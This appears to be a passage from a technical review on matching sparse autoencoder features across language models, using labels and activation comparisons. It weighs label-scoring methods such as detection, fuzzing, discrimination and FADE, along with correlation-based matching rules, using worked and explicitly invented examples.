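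Coarse labels can also result from how an SAE divides up a concept. In 2023, researchers trained dictionaries of different sizes on the same one-layer language model. The dictionary with 512 entries had one feature for strings in base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 entries had three such features, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three features in the 4,096-entry dictionary, one fires mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. These two predict largely the same next tokens, except that the digit feature gives less weight to further digits, because the tokenizer would have merged two neighbouring digits into a single token. The third feature had no obvious pattern until the researchers decoded the strings that activated it most and found stretches of ordinary text.

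"Base64 strings" is an accurate label for all three features, and a labeller would have to decode the excerpts to write a more precise one for the third. If two models each had the same three features, matching by this label would produce nine pairs, three of them correct. The problem gets worse with larger dictionaries. Another dictionary for the same model has over a hundred features that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different context. These features also favour different next words. One for "the" in machine learning text favours words such as "dataset" and "classifier", while one for abstract algebra favours "quotient" and "subgroup".

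Two dictionaries may also divide a concept at different points. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe how "math" may split into "algebra", "geometry" and so on as a dictionary grows, and find that this splitting is not robust. One model's SAE might separate algebra from geometry while the other's separates textbook exercises from research papers. If all these features are labelled "mathematics", each will appear to have a counterpart in the other model even though no two fire on the same inputs.

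### Collisions among machine-written labels

Most matching studies use labels written by language models, and McCann did not measure how often these labels repeat across features. McCann predicts that they repeat at least as often as human labels, because automated pipelines examine fewer activations and score labels by how well they predict when a feature fires, which a generic label can do well. This is plausible, but the human labels in McCann's collection describe features from a few narrow tasks. A language model labelling a random sample would have more varied features to describe, so its labels might repeat less often.

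He and colleagues have since compared every pair among 2,000 features from layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, measuring the cosine similarity of the features' decoder vectors and of their embedded labels. They selected the 10% of pairs with the least similar decoder vectors and calculated what share of these were also among the 10% of all pairs with the most similar labels. If labels had no relation to decoder vectors, that share would be about 10%.

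The figure was 15.92% for Neuronpedia's default labels (written by GPT-4o mini), 6.66% for labels written by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 3.74% for labels from SAEExplainer. The default labels therefore did worse than labels assigned at random would have. One possible reason is that the vectors with the lowest cosine similarity point in partly opposite directions, and features with opposite directions may still concern the same subject, as "singular" and "plural" do. In one pair with dissimilar vectors, the default labels were "Technical terms related to web development and design" and "Technical terms related to databases and software development". SAEExplainer's label for one of these features was about HTML and CSS styling, and its label for the other was about code that fills and migrates databases.

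These percentages are not collision rates in McCann's sense, because similar labels need not be identical. The cut-off also adjusts to each labeller, so one that used almost the same words for every feature would still have only a tenth of its pairs in the top tenth. He and colleagues therefore also report the average label similarity for the dissimilar pairs, which was 0.475 for Neuronpedia's default labels, 0.406 for Claude's and 0.383 for their own. These are raw cosine similarities, so some of the difference may come from the labellers' writing styles.

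He and colleagues tested no human-written labels, so their results can't show whether people or machines write coarser ones. But the results are a reason to be wary of matches based on Neuronpedia's default labels. For the same 2,000 features, dissimilar features appeared among the closest matches more than twice as often with those labels as with Claude's, and about four times as often as with SAEExplainer's.

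## Testing whether a label is good enough to match on

A researcher who distrusts default labels could score every label first, then match features using only the labels that score well. In three common scoring methods, a judge, usually a language model, is given only the label and some texts, and the label is scored by how well the judge predicts the feature's behaviour. The methods differ in what the judge has to predict.

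### Detection, fuzzing and simulation

For a *detection score*, the judge decides whether the feature fires anywhere in each text. Paulo and colleagues used 200 texts per feature when they compared ways of writing labels. The feature fired in 100 of them, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and stayed at zero in the other 100. The score is the judge's accuracy or a similar measure, and guessing gives 0.5.

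Fuzzing tests the label token by token. The researcher marks tokens in each text, sometimes those on which the feature fired and sometimes others, and the judge decides which texts are marked correctly. For the feature that fires on "the" in machine learning text, the label "the word 'the'" would score well on fuzzing because it names the right token, but badly on detection because nearly every English text contains the word. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores.

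In simulation, the oldest of the three, the judge predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token. Bills and colleagues introduced it for GPT-2's neurons. If $a_t$ is the true activation on token $t$ and $\hat{a}_t$ is the predicted one, the score is their correlation:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (\hat{a}_t - \bar{\hat{a}})^2}}$$

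Paulo and colleagues put the cost of scoring labels for 100,000 features, with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as judge, at $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and at least $3,600 for simulation. They also had people rate how well 81 labels fitted texts that the features fired on. Fuzzing scores had a rank correlation of 0.69 with these ratings, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. The raters looked at one feature at a time, so their ratings can't show whether a label fitted that feature better than it fitted another feature.

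In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) found that scores for individual features are also unstable. They scored about 250 features per experiment, changed one part of the pipeline at a time, and calculated the share of variation in scores that came from lasting differences between features. A value of 1 would mean that every feature kept its score. When they changed only the random draw of activating texts, the value for detection was 0.18 on Pythia-160M and 0.07 on Apertus-8B, and the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another hardly more than expected by chance. Fuzzing, which had agreed best with people in the earlier study, was unreliable even when only the wording of the label changed (0.24 and 0.27). The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.66 and 0.69 across four different bodies of text, so the average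 does not reveal this instability. A researcher who matched only features with a detection score above 0.8 might therefore match a different set each time she ran the pipeline.

### Why a high score does not single out a feature

Even a perfectly stable detection score wouldn't show whether a label distinguishes one feature from others, which matching requires. If "plural nouns" scores 0.95 for one feature, a judge can use the label to predict when that feature fires, but the label might work just as well for the other 100 features in McCann's largest collision cluster.

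McCann states that if two features have the same label and fire on exactly the same texts in an evaluation set, any score that depends only on the label and on which texts activate the feature is the same for both. This follows because both inputs to the score are equal. McCann says a similar argument applies to fuzzing and simulation, though for simulation the two features would also have to fire equally strongly.

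McCann concedes that the condition is strong. It also limits what the proposition shows, because two features that fire on exactly the same texts would pass an activation test on those texts, and matching them would be reasonable unless their effects differed. The troublesome pairs fire on different texts. McCann argues that features with the same label usually fire on similar texts, since an expert would otherwise have described them differently. McCann therefore expects their scores to be close, but the paper doesn't measure whether they are.

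A weaker version of the result holds when the firing is only similar. Suppose $f$ and $g$ differ on 5% of a fixed set of texts. The judge gives the same answers for both because they share a label, and the correct answers differ on only 5% of the texts, so its accuracy for the two can differ by at most 0.05.

In practice each feature has its own set of texts, half activating and half not, and then two features can get the same high score without firing together at all. Suppose that a share $h$ of all texts fit a label, and that a feature fires on a share $q$ of those texts and on no others. A judge who applies the label perfectly accepts every activating text but also accepts some non-activating ones, which gives a detection score of

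$$1 - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{h(1-q)}{1-hq}$$

Suppose 30% of texts contain a plural noun, and one feature fires on half of these texts while a second fires on the other half. Both features get a detection score of 0.91 with the label "plural nouns", although no text activates both. If 60% of texts contained a plural noun, the scores would fall to 0.79. A coarse label therefore lowers the score noticeably when its subject is very common, but hardly at all when its subject is rare. If one text in 1,000 contains a base64 string, and one feature fires on half of those texts and another on the rest, each scores above 0.999 with the label "base64 strings".

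### Scoring a label against similar features

The weakness in detection comes from the non-activating texts, most of which have nothing to do with the label. McCann's *discrimination score* replaces them with texts that activate a similar feature. For a feature $f$ with label $E(f)$, the researcher picks a set $D(f)$ of $k$ similar features, called neighbours. For each neighbour $g$ she draws pairs of texts, one ($t^+$) that activates $f$ but not $g$, and one ($t^-$) that activates $g$ but not $f$. The judge $J$ reads the label and estimates the probability that each text activates the feature it describes. The score is the share of pairs in which $t^+$ gets the higher estimate, averaged over the neighbours:

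$$S_{\text{disc}}(f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{g \in D(f)} \Pr\big[\,J(t^+, E(f)) > J(t^-, E(f))\,\big]$$

As written, the formula gives no credit for ties. If the judge gave the same estimate to every text with a plural noun, the label "plural nouns" would score 0 instead of the 0.5 that McCann describes, so it makes sense to count a tie as half a success.

In a constructed example, feature $f$ fires on plural subjects, one neighbour fires on plural objects, and the other fires on plural nouns after prepositions. The researcher draws ten pairs of texts for each neighbour and tries two labels for $f$. One pair is "The dogs bark" and "The girl feeds the dogs". The judge can only guess between them with the label "plural nouns", but has reason to choose the first with "plural nouns as subjects".

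| Neighbour fires on | Correct with "plural nouns" | Correct with "plural nouns as subjects" |
|---|---|---|
| Plural objects | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Plural nouns after prepositions | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Discrimination score | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The two errors with the finer label might come from sentences such as "At the gates stands a guard", where the judge mistakes "gates" for the subject.

McCann would choose as neighbours the features with the highest Jaccard similarity to $f$, which is the number of texts that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. This finds features that often fire together but misses those that divide a subject cleanly between them. The two base64 features in the calculation above have a Jaccard similarity of 0, so neither would count as the other's neighbour. For matching, it would be safer to also include every feature with the same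 or a similar label. McCann also mentions choosing neighbours by their decoder vectors or by embeddings, and conjectures that the choice would not much change how labels rank. If two features fire on exactly the same texts, the score can't be computed because there are no texts to put in the pairs, and only a causal test could tell the features apart.

McCann estimates that the score, with eight neighbours and four pairs for each, takes about 32 times as much compute as a detection score. That seems too high, since 32 pairs contain 64 texts and Paulo and colleagues gave their judge 200 texts per feature. But 32 pairs are too few to score a single feature precisely. If a label's true score is 0.5, the standard error would be about 0.09, so a measured 0.65 could easily be due to chance.

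McCann also proposes a simpler correction that divides the detection score by the size of the collision cluster and needs no judge. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would become 0.009. The result depends on how many features someone happened to label, and a labeller could avoid the penalty by rewording the label, so it is better as a warning sign than as a measurement.

McCann proposed the discrimination score but didn't run it, and no later study appears to have run it either. Meng et al. evaluate their labels by how often a judge finds that they agree with Neuronpedia's. He et al. come closer by measuring the gap in activation between texts written to activate a feature and texts that a language model writes that should activate it only weakly. The second set doesn't have to activate any similar feature, however, so a label that fits a hundred features could still produce a large gap.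 In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) reported difficulty telling thematically similar features apart in open SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B. The discrimination score could also help test this observation.

### Drawing the neighbours from the second model

To match features between models, a label has to exclude the other candidates in the second model. The researcher runs models A and B on the same texts and records which texts activate each feature. Recording activation by text is simplest because the two models may split words into tokens differently. For a feature $f$ in A and its proposed partner in B, the neighbours are the other features in B that activate most like $f$ or have much the same label. Each $t^+$ now activates $f$ in A but not the neighbour in B, and each $t^-$ activates the neighbour but not $f$.

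A score near 0.5 means A's label fits several features in B about as well as it fits $f$, so matching by label is the same as choosing among them at random. A score near 0.9 means the label rules out most of the wrong candidates. Even a high score doesn't show that the partner is right, because the labeller of B may have mislabelled a feature for plural objects as "plural nouns as subjects". The researcher should also repeat the test in the other direction, with B's label and neighbours from A, since one label may be much broader than the other.

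This version requires activation records from both models, and anyone who has those could compare the features directly, so it is mainly useful on a sample. If labels score 0.9 on a few hundred randomly chosen features, a researcher has some reason to rely on them for the rest of the dictionary. If they score 0.55, she should stop matching by label.

### What FADE separates

A low detection score can mean that the label is vague or wrong, or that the feature responds to several things. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single score with four that help tell such faults apart.

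| Measure | What the researcher compares | What a low value suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Clarity | Activations on texts that a language model wrote from the label, and on random natural texts | The label is too vague, or wrong |
| Responsiveness | Activations on natural texts that contain the concept, and on those that don't | The feature fires no more strongly when the concept is present |
| Purity | How many of the strongest activations fall on texts with the concept | The feature also responds to other things |
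| Faithfulness | How often the model writes about the concept while the researcher scales the feature up or down | The feature has little influence on that kind of output |

Clarity and responsiveness have the same formula, $|2p - 1|$, where $p$ is the probability that a text with the concept activates the feature more strongly than a text without it. Purity is an average precision. The researcher ranks the texts from strongest to weakest activation. For each text with the concept, they calculate what share of the texts up to and including that one contain the concept, and then they average those shares. Faithfulness is the largest increase in concept-related output that any scaling of the feature produces, divided by the largest possible increase.

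In one example, a feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because natural texts that activate the feature do mention belts. Clarity is low because a language model told to write about belts seldom uses that expression. Another feature's label correctly describes its main concept, but purity is low because the feature also responds to other things. Matching by label would wrongly pair the first feature with features for leather belts, and would miss everything else that the second feature responds to.

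None of the four measures compares one feature with another, but clarity can still help with matching because its test texts come from the label, not the feature. Suppose a language model writes 100 texts from a label that two features share, and 90 of them activate the first feature and 90 activate the second. At least 80 must activate both. If only 50 activate each feature, there may be no overlap. The minimum overlap is guaranteed only for the kind of texts a language model writes from the label, which are likely to be typical examples.

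Neuronpedia's labels do poorly on this measure. For 1,000 features in one layer of Gemma 2 2B, Puri and colleagues found a mean clarity of 0.43 with a dictionary of about 16,000 entries and 0.29 with one of about 65,000. Purity was 0.60 with the smaller dictionary and 0.56 with the larger. They suggest that the finer concepts in larger dictionaries are harder to put into words.

They also checked whether labels with high simulation scores were better. Among descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, the top tenth by simulation score had only slightly higher clarity and responsiveness than the rest of the sample, and lower purity. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a neuron has the effects its label suggests. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 neurons and found that the neurons had little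 or no causal effect of the kind the labels described, even for the most confident labels.

### Good scores from untrained transformers

Labels can score well even when the model has learned nothing. McCann reports that *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) found similar label scores for SAEs trained on transformers with random weights and SAEs trained on trained transformers.

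One likely explanation is that even an untrained transformer turns each token into its own vector. An SAE can then find features that fire on particular words, and a label that names the word will predict the firing well. Two untrained models with the same vocabulary could therefore yield many matching labels. Those matches might even pass an activation test, since both features fire on the same word. But a universality claim needs evidence that training led both models to the same features, and these matches would only show that the models processed the same text.

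A study could control for this by including an untrained copy of one model. The researcher would train an SAE on the copy, label its features with the same pipeline, and count its matches with model A. If A had, for example, 200 label matches with the trained model B and 150 with the untrained copy, the count of 200 would be weak evidence of what B had learned. The researcher could also check which labels account for the difference, because a label about an abstract subject is less likely than a label for a single word to come from an untrained model.

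### One language in two scripts

All of these scores measure how well a label performs on the test texts, which are usually of the same kind as the texts used to write the label. Bills and colleagues warned that a high-scoring label could do very poorly on unfamiliar kinds of text, because it describes only a correlation. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which uses both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. A fixed rule converts one alphabet into the other without loss, so a sentence's script can change while its language, wording and meaning stay the same.

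Karne took 300 sentences on news, travel and general knowledge from a collection of professional translations, and prepared each one in English, Russian, Serbian Latin and Serbian Cyrillic. Every version had a paraphrase, which native speakers checked, and an unrelated sentence of similar length as a control. Karne ran all 3,600 texts through Gemma 3 27B and recorded which SAE features were active on the last token of each.

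Karne looked for features that follow meaning by keeping those that fired on both the English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, which differ in language, script and wording. Their labels came from Claude Sonnet through Neuronpedia. A second model discarded labels about spelling, formatting or a particular language and kept those about content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "musical instruments". The *miss rate* is the share of cases in which a feature that fired on both the English and Russian versions of a sentence failed to fire on another version.

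| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian Latin | Serbian Cyrillic | Cyrillic ÷ Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% | 1.02 |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% | 1.11 |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% | 1.17 |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% | 1.35 |

At layer 53, the miss rate averaged over the two Serbian scripts is 30.1%, about four times the rate for an English paraphrase, compared with 1.4 times at layer 16. The difference in miss rate between the two scripts grows with depth, from nothing measurable at layer 16 to a ratio of 1.35 at layer 53 (95% interval 1.23 to 1.48). The feature labelled "Olympic athletes" fired on a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic. On the unrelated control sentences, the features failed to fire 77 to 96% of the time, so they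 were responding to content to a considerable degree.

The fourfold figure probably overstates the difference between languages. Karne selected features that had fired on the English original, which gives a reworded English sentence an advantage, and therefore treats the cross-language miss rates as upper bounds. Karne also recorded only the last token, so a feature that fired only earlier in the sentence counts as a miss, and translations can end on different words. The comparison between scripts avoids both problems because Karne used neither Serbian version to select features, and the two contain the same words in the same order. Labels from Gemini gave almost the same ratio at layer 53 (1.36), and the ratio was 1.33 in Gemma 3 12B and 1.18 in Gemma 3 1B. Karne did not test the labels on models outside the Gemma family.

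Karne also checked 60 of the misses by hand. The label at least partly described the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labelled concept in only 58%. In the other 42%, the feature had fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence that did not contain the labelled concept. Some misses therefore result from labels that leave out part of what activates the feature, not from a failure to recognise the labelled concept in Serbian. This was one person's judgement on a small sample, but it suggests that the miss rates combine two different faults in the labels.

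Karne attributes the overall pattern to features working best on the forms of text a model has seen most often. Russian makes up 6 to 7% of pages in a large web archive and Serbian less than 0.3%, and Serbian appears more often in Latin script than in Cyrillic. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, though Karne had only estimates of what Gemma saw in training.

The same problem would arise in comparing features between models, which Karne did not do. Suppose models A and B each have a feature labelled "Olympic athletes", and A's training data included much more Serbian. Both features might fire on every English sentence about Olympic athletes, so a detection score, a discrimination score and an activation test in English would show no difference. If A's feature missed 10% of the Serbian Cyrillic sentences on the subject and B's missed 35%, at least a quarter of those sentences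 would activate A's feature but not B's. A researcher who tested the pair only in English could claim a match for English text, but would need to run both models on Serbian before claiming a match for the concept.

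## Checking matches by comparing activations on the same inputs

A researcher with activation records for both models can check directly whether two features fire together. She runs both models on the same corpus, measures how closely the activations in each pair agree, and counts how many label matches pass. The count depends on how she aligns the texts, measures agreement and chooses which features to pair.

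### Running both models on one corpus

The comparison needs a value for each feature on the same pieces of text in both models. If the models share a tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the researcher can compare activations token by token. Lan and colleagues studied only pairs of models with the same tokenizer for this reason. If the tokenizers differ, "malamutes" may be a single token in one model and two tokens, "malam" and "utes", in the other. One solution is to compare word by word, using each feature's highest activation on any of the word's tokens.

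Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, avoided having to align tokens by comparing two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, which each turn a whole text into one vector. But the inputs were not always identical, because the researchers cut texts off at 10,000 characters for Gemini and at 256 tokens for Nemotron. A long text could therefore activate a Gemini feature through a passage that Nemotron never received.

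The corpus also has to be large, because most SAE features fire rarely. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small, with 24,576 features per layer. On two million tokens, at least 96% of the possible pairs between two of the middle layers fired together ten times or fewer. On ten million tokens, the figure was 86%. Most of these pairs are unrelated and would seldom fire together in any corpus, but a high correlation based on only a few joint firings may be an accident. If two features each fire only once and happen to do so on the same token, their correlation is 1.

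Lan and colleagues used about 30,000 tokens for their Pythia models and 22,500 for Gemma. A feature that is active on one token in 10,000 would fire about three times in the larger sample. They report that their results did not change drastically with other datasets or numbers of tokens. But these results are scores for whole sets of features, which can be stable even if many individual pairs are not.

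### Correlation and overlap

The Pearson correlation of two features has the same formula as a simulation score, with the second feature's activations in place of the judge's predictions. It is 1 when one feature's activation is an increasing linear function of the other's, and 0 when there is no linear relationship. The researcher can compute it from running totals of the activations, their squares and their products, so she can process the corpus in batches and discard the activations after each one. Balcells and colleagues did this because a full record of the activations would have contained about three trillion values.

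McCann proposed using the Jaccard index to choose a feature's neighbours. Counted by token, the index is the number of tokens that activate both features divided by the number that activate at least one. It ignores how strongly the features fire, but it requires a rule for what counts as firing. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as active when it reached at least 20% of its own maximum, because maximum activations varied too widely for a single cut-off.

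The two measures can give very different scores. In a constructed example, models A and B each have a feature labelled "plural nouns", and the corpus has 1,000 tokens. A's feature fires on 60 plural subjects, and B's fires on 60 plural nouns for people. Both fire on 20 tokens, such as "teachers" in "The teachers arrive", which are a fifth of the 100 tokens where at least one of them fires. The table gives their scores for three patterns of activation strength.

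| Activation strength | Pearson | Jaccard, any firing | Jaccard, at least 20% of maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal on all firing tokens | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 on shared tokens, 1 elsewhere | 0.98 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 1 on shared tokens, 10 elsewhere | −0.04 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

In the second row, both features respond most strongly to plural subjects that name people, and the weak activations on other nouns hardly affect the correlation. Whether the features match depends on whether those weak activations matter to either model, and neither measure can show that. In the third row, the features overlap on the same 20 tokens but respond most strongly to different ones. Reporting both measures and the cut-off for firing would let a reader tell these cases apart.

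A Jaccard index of 0.2 can also come from a broad feature and a narrow one, such as when A's feature fires on 100 plural nouns and B's fires on only 20 of those. To detect this, the researcher can compute the share of each feature's firings on which the other also fires. Balcells and colleagues call these shares sufficiency and necessity. Here the share is 20% for A's feature and 100% for B's, while in the example above it is 33% for both. Neither pair is a good candidate for the same feature, but in the pair here, A's feature fires whenever B's does.

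### Choosing partners

A researcher who wants to count shared features must also decide which pairs to keep. Suppose the correlations between two features in A and two in B are as follows, and that a match needs at least 0.7:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| A2 | 0.75 | 0.10 |

Best match pairs each feature in A with its most correlated feature in B. A1 and A2 are both paired with B1, so the researcher reports that two features in A have a counterpart. In *Semantic Convergence*, Son, Rathore and colleagues (2025) compared this rule with a one-to-one version that repeatedly takes the most correlated pair still available. In this example, the one-to-one version pairs A1 with B1, which leaves A2 with B2. The correlation between A2 and B2 is 0.10, far too low to count as a match, so the researcher reports only one.

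Peng and colleagues instead looked for the largest possible number of one-to-one matches above the threshold. In this example, their method finds two (A1 with B2, and A2 with B1) by leaving out the strongest pair. For some analyses, they used a stricter rule, which counts a pair only if neither feature has another partner above the threshold. That rule would find no matches here. The four rules therefore give counts of two, one, two and zero from the same correlations.

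Taking the most correlated pairs first is better suited to finding a particular feature's counterpart, while the largest possible matching is better suited to estimating how much two dictionaries have in common. Both one-to-one rules need a minimum similarity, because otherwise every feature in the smaller dictionary gets a partner, however poor the match.

Large dictionaries also require a shortcut, because two with 131,072 features each have about 17 billion possible pairs. Peng and colleagues compressed each feature's activation record into 512 numbers, used those to shortlist 32 candidates per feature in each direction, and computed exact correlations only for the candidates. The shortlist can miss a feature's true partner, so their counts are lower bounds.

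### Isolating what the label contributes

To check label matches, the researcher compares how similar the activations are for pairs with the same label and for pairs with different labels. Two random features almost never fire together, so if the different-label pairs are chosen at random, pairs matched by nearly any label that names the right subject will have more similar activations. A harder comparison uses pairs whose labels differ but concern the same subject, such as "plural nouns" in model A and "names of animals" in model B.

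Suppose a researcher draws 200 pairs of each kind and finds these numbers above each threshold (all the figures are invented):

| Minimum Pearson correlation | Same label | Different label, same subject | Unrelated labels | Confirmed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 140 | 96 | 4 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 | 90 | 40 | 0 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.06 |

At a threshold of 0.5, 45% of pairs with the same label pass, compared with 20% of pairs that share only a subject. A shared label is therefore weaker evidence than it seems when the comparison is with unrelated labels. The share of matches confirmed falls from 70% to 6% as the threshold rises, so a single figure would depend on the researcher's choice of threshold as much as on the quality of the labels.

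The groups should be alike in everything but whether the labels match. Each same-label pair needs a comparison pair from the same two layers, with similar firing rates because features that fire often overlap more by chance. Large collision clusters contain so many possible pairs that they would dominate the sample. Drawing one pair per label avoids this, but the result then describes a typical label rather than a typical feature.

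The researcher should also run the comparison in reverse, starting from pairs that fire alike and counting how many have the same label. If 300 pairs across the two dictionaries correlate above 0.5 and 90 of them have matching labels, matching by label misses 70% of the pairs that an activation test finds.

Lan and colleagues came close to such a test when they tried pairing features by semantic similarity alone. They report good results in some examples but not consistently, and suggest the pairs may have been of lower quality. They could tell because their later measurements depend on correct pairs.

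### Neurons in models trained from different starting points

Gurnee and colleagues compared five GPT-2 models that had the same design and training data, which favoured agreement. They ran all five on 100 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text, and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in each of the others.

The best of tens of thousands of correlations can be fairly high even if no neuron has a true counterpart. Gurnee and colleagues therefore built a baseline by replacing the neurons in each layer of the other models with random mixtures of those neurons. If individual neurons had no special role, a mixture would match as well as a neuron does. For neuron $i$, they defined the excess correlation as

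$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(\max_j \rho_{i,j}^{m} - \max_j \bar{\rho}_{i,j}^{\,m}\right)$$

where $m$ runs over the four other models, $\rho$ is the correlation with a neuron and $\bar{\rho}$ the correlation with a mixture. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5. In one GPT2-medium model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons passed, or about 1.3%. The figure was also about 1.3% for Pythia-160M, but 4.16% for GPT2-small.

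The neurons that passed were usually inactive and occasionally very active, as one would expect of units that respond to one thing. The activations of most other neurons followed something close to a bell curve. A neuron's best match also tended to be at a similar depth in the other model. For most neurons, the choice of comparison model made little difference. The highest and lowest of a neuron's four best correlations, one for each model, differed by 0.05 on average.

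### SAE features in different models

SAE features should be better candidates for matching if they separate what neurons mix together. Lan and colleagues paired each feature with its most correlated feature in another model, for eight pairs of models including Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M and Gemma 1 2B with Gemma 2 2B. They discarded feature pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or similar tokens, pairs with no keyword in common among the five tokens that activated each feature most, and cases in which several features had the same partner. About 10 to 30% of the feature pairs remained.

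Lan and colleagues set no minimum correlation, so that percentage is not a rate of activation matches. The keyword rule also makes the remaining pairs look more alike in subject than they would if chosen by correlation alone. They mainly asked whether the paired features relate to one another similarly in each model. For example, if the feature for joy is close to the one for delight and far from the one for anger in model A, the same may be true of the matched features in model B.

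Lan and colleagues compared the paired features' decoder vectors in two ways. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) reduces each model's vectors to their main directions, finds the combinations of those directions that correlate best across the paired features, and averages the resulting correlations. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between features within each model and correlates the two lists. As a baseline, they shuffled the pairs.

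They also compared groups of features whose strongest tokens included keywords for a concept. For emotions, the SVCCA score between a middle layer of each Pythia model was 0.83, compared with 0.15 after shuffling the feature pairs. Between the two Gemma models it was 0.60, compared with 0.12. Countries scored 0.72 in Pythia but only 0.39 in Gemma, where shuffled pairs averaged 0.17 and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The groups are small, with 24 emotion features in the Pythia comparison and 21 country features in the Gemma one. Shuffled scores are higher in small groups, so a score is meaningful only when compared with the shuffled score for the same group.

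Shuffling partners within a group removed most of the agreement, which is evidence that the correlations often found the right partners. These results are weaker evidence about any one pair. Lan and colleagues note that a set of pairs with an average activation correlation of about 0.6 can have an SVCCA score as low as 0.03.

Son and colleagues found a similar mismatch between activation correlations and SVCCA scores when they compared Gemma 2 2B with Gemma 2 9B. SVCCA, which compares how the features' decoder vectors are arranged, was highest between middle layers, at 0.73 with one-to-one pairs and 0.69 when features could share a partner. Activation correlations peaked in other layers, and some of the highest were between the last layers tested, where SVCCA scores were much lower.

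Son and colleagues built their concept groups by asking GPT-4o for three lists of keywords, keeping the unambiguous words that appeared in all three, and adding narrower terms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. They then merged pairs of groups. Emotions merged with time scored 0.62, and countries merged with people scored 0.03, compared with 0.13 for each pair after shuffling. They suggest that the models are unlikely to group countries and people together in training. However, the first score comes from layer 10 of both models, while the second comes from layer 10 of the smaller model and layer 19 of the larger, so the choice of layers may explain some of the difference.

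All these comparisons are between transformers from the same or closely related families. *Towards Universality* (Wang et al., 2025) also used correlation to compare SAE features in Pythia with those in Mamba, a language model with a different architecture, and reported that most features were similar.

### How dictionary size changes the count

Peng and colleagues compared their two embedding models on 89.2 million texts. For each model they trained SAEs of nine sizes, from 512 to 131,072 features, then matched features between SAEs of equal size at minimum correlations of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Larger SAEs had more matches, but the matches generally made up a smaller fraction of their features. In the largest SAEs, they found about 11,000 matches at 0.7, or 8% of each SAE's features, and about 27,000 at 0.5, or 21%.

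The totals used for these percentages include features that never fire, and the counts are lower bounds. A perfect score is also unrealistic, because even two SAEs trained on the same model from different random seeds learn partly different features.

The fraction could fall even if the models have as much in common as the smaller dictionaries suggest. Peng and colleagues argue that a small SAE learns the most common features in its training data, and that larger ones keep many of these and add rarer ones. In support of this, they found that within each model, the more common features in mid-sized and large dictionaries were more likely to have a counterpart in every larger dictionary. If rare features are also harder to match across models, the fraction will fall even as the number of shared features grows. A claim that two models share 20% of their features is therefore incomplete without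 the size of the dictionaries.

### Pairs on which labels and activations disagree

Balcells and colleagues list randomly chosen pairs of labels for features in neighbouring layers of one model, at different levels of activation similarity. GPT-3.5 wrote the labels, and the activations come from ten million tokens of the Pile.

| Label in one layer | Label in the next layer | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
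| "terms related to financial derivatives" | "terms related to financial derivatives" | Jaccard 0.916 |
| "words related to seriousness or urgency" | "words related to seriousness and urgency" | Jaccard 0.486 |
| "technology-related terms and concepts" | "terms related to digital technologies, tools, and platforms" | Pearson 0.208 |
| "proper nouns of people's names" | "the name 'Don' in various contexts" | Pearson 0.976 |
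| "questions or debates revolving around specific topics" | "phrases indicating doubt or uncertainty" | Jaccard 0.982 |

Any reasonable judge would accept the first two pairs, but in the second pair the features fire together on less than half of the tokens that activate either one. A lenient judge would accept the technology labels despite a correlation of 0.208. A strict judge would reject the last two pairs, even though their features fire almost identically. Because Balcells and colleagues sampled pairs by similarity, the table can't show how often labels and activations disagree.

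In many cases where features fired alike but had different labels, one label was wrong. GPT-3.5 described one feature as "words related to padding or cushioning" and its partner in the next layer as words for objects with flat surfaces. Their activations have a correlation of 0.99, and the first feature responds to the words "pad" and "pads". In another pair, both features respond to the string "aur". One label correctly describes this, but the other is "names followed by a country or position". Comparing activations can therefore help correct labels as well as check matches.

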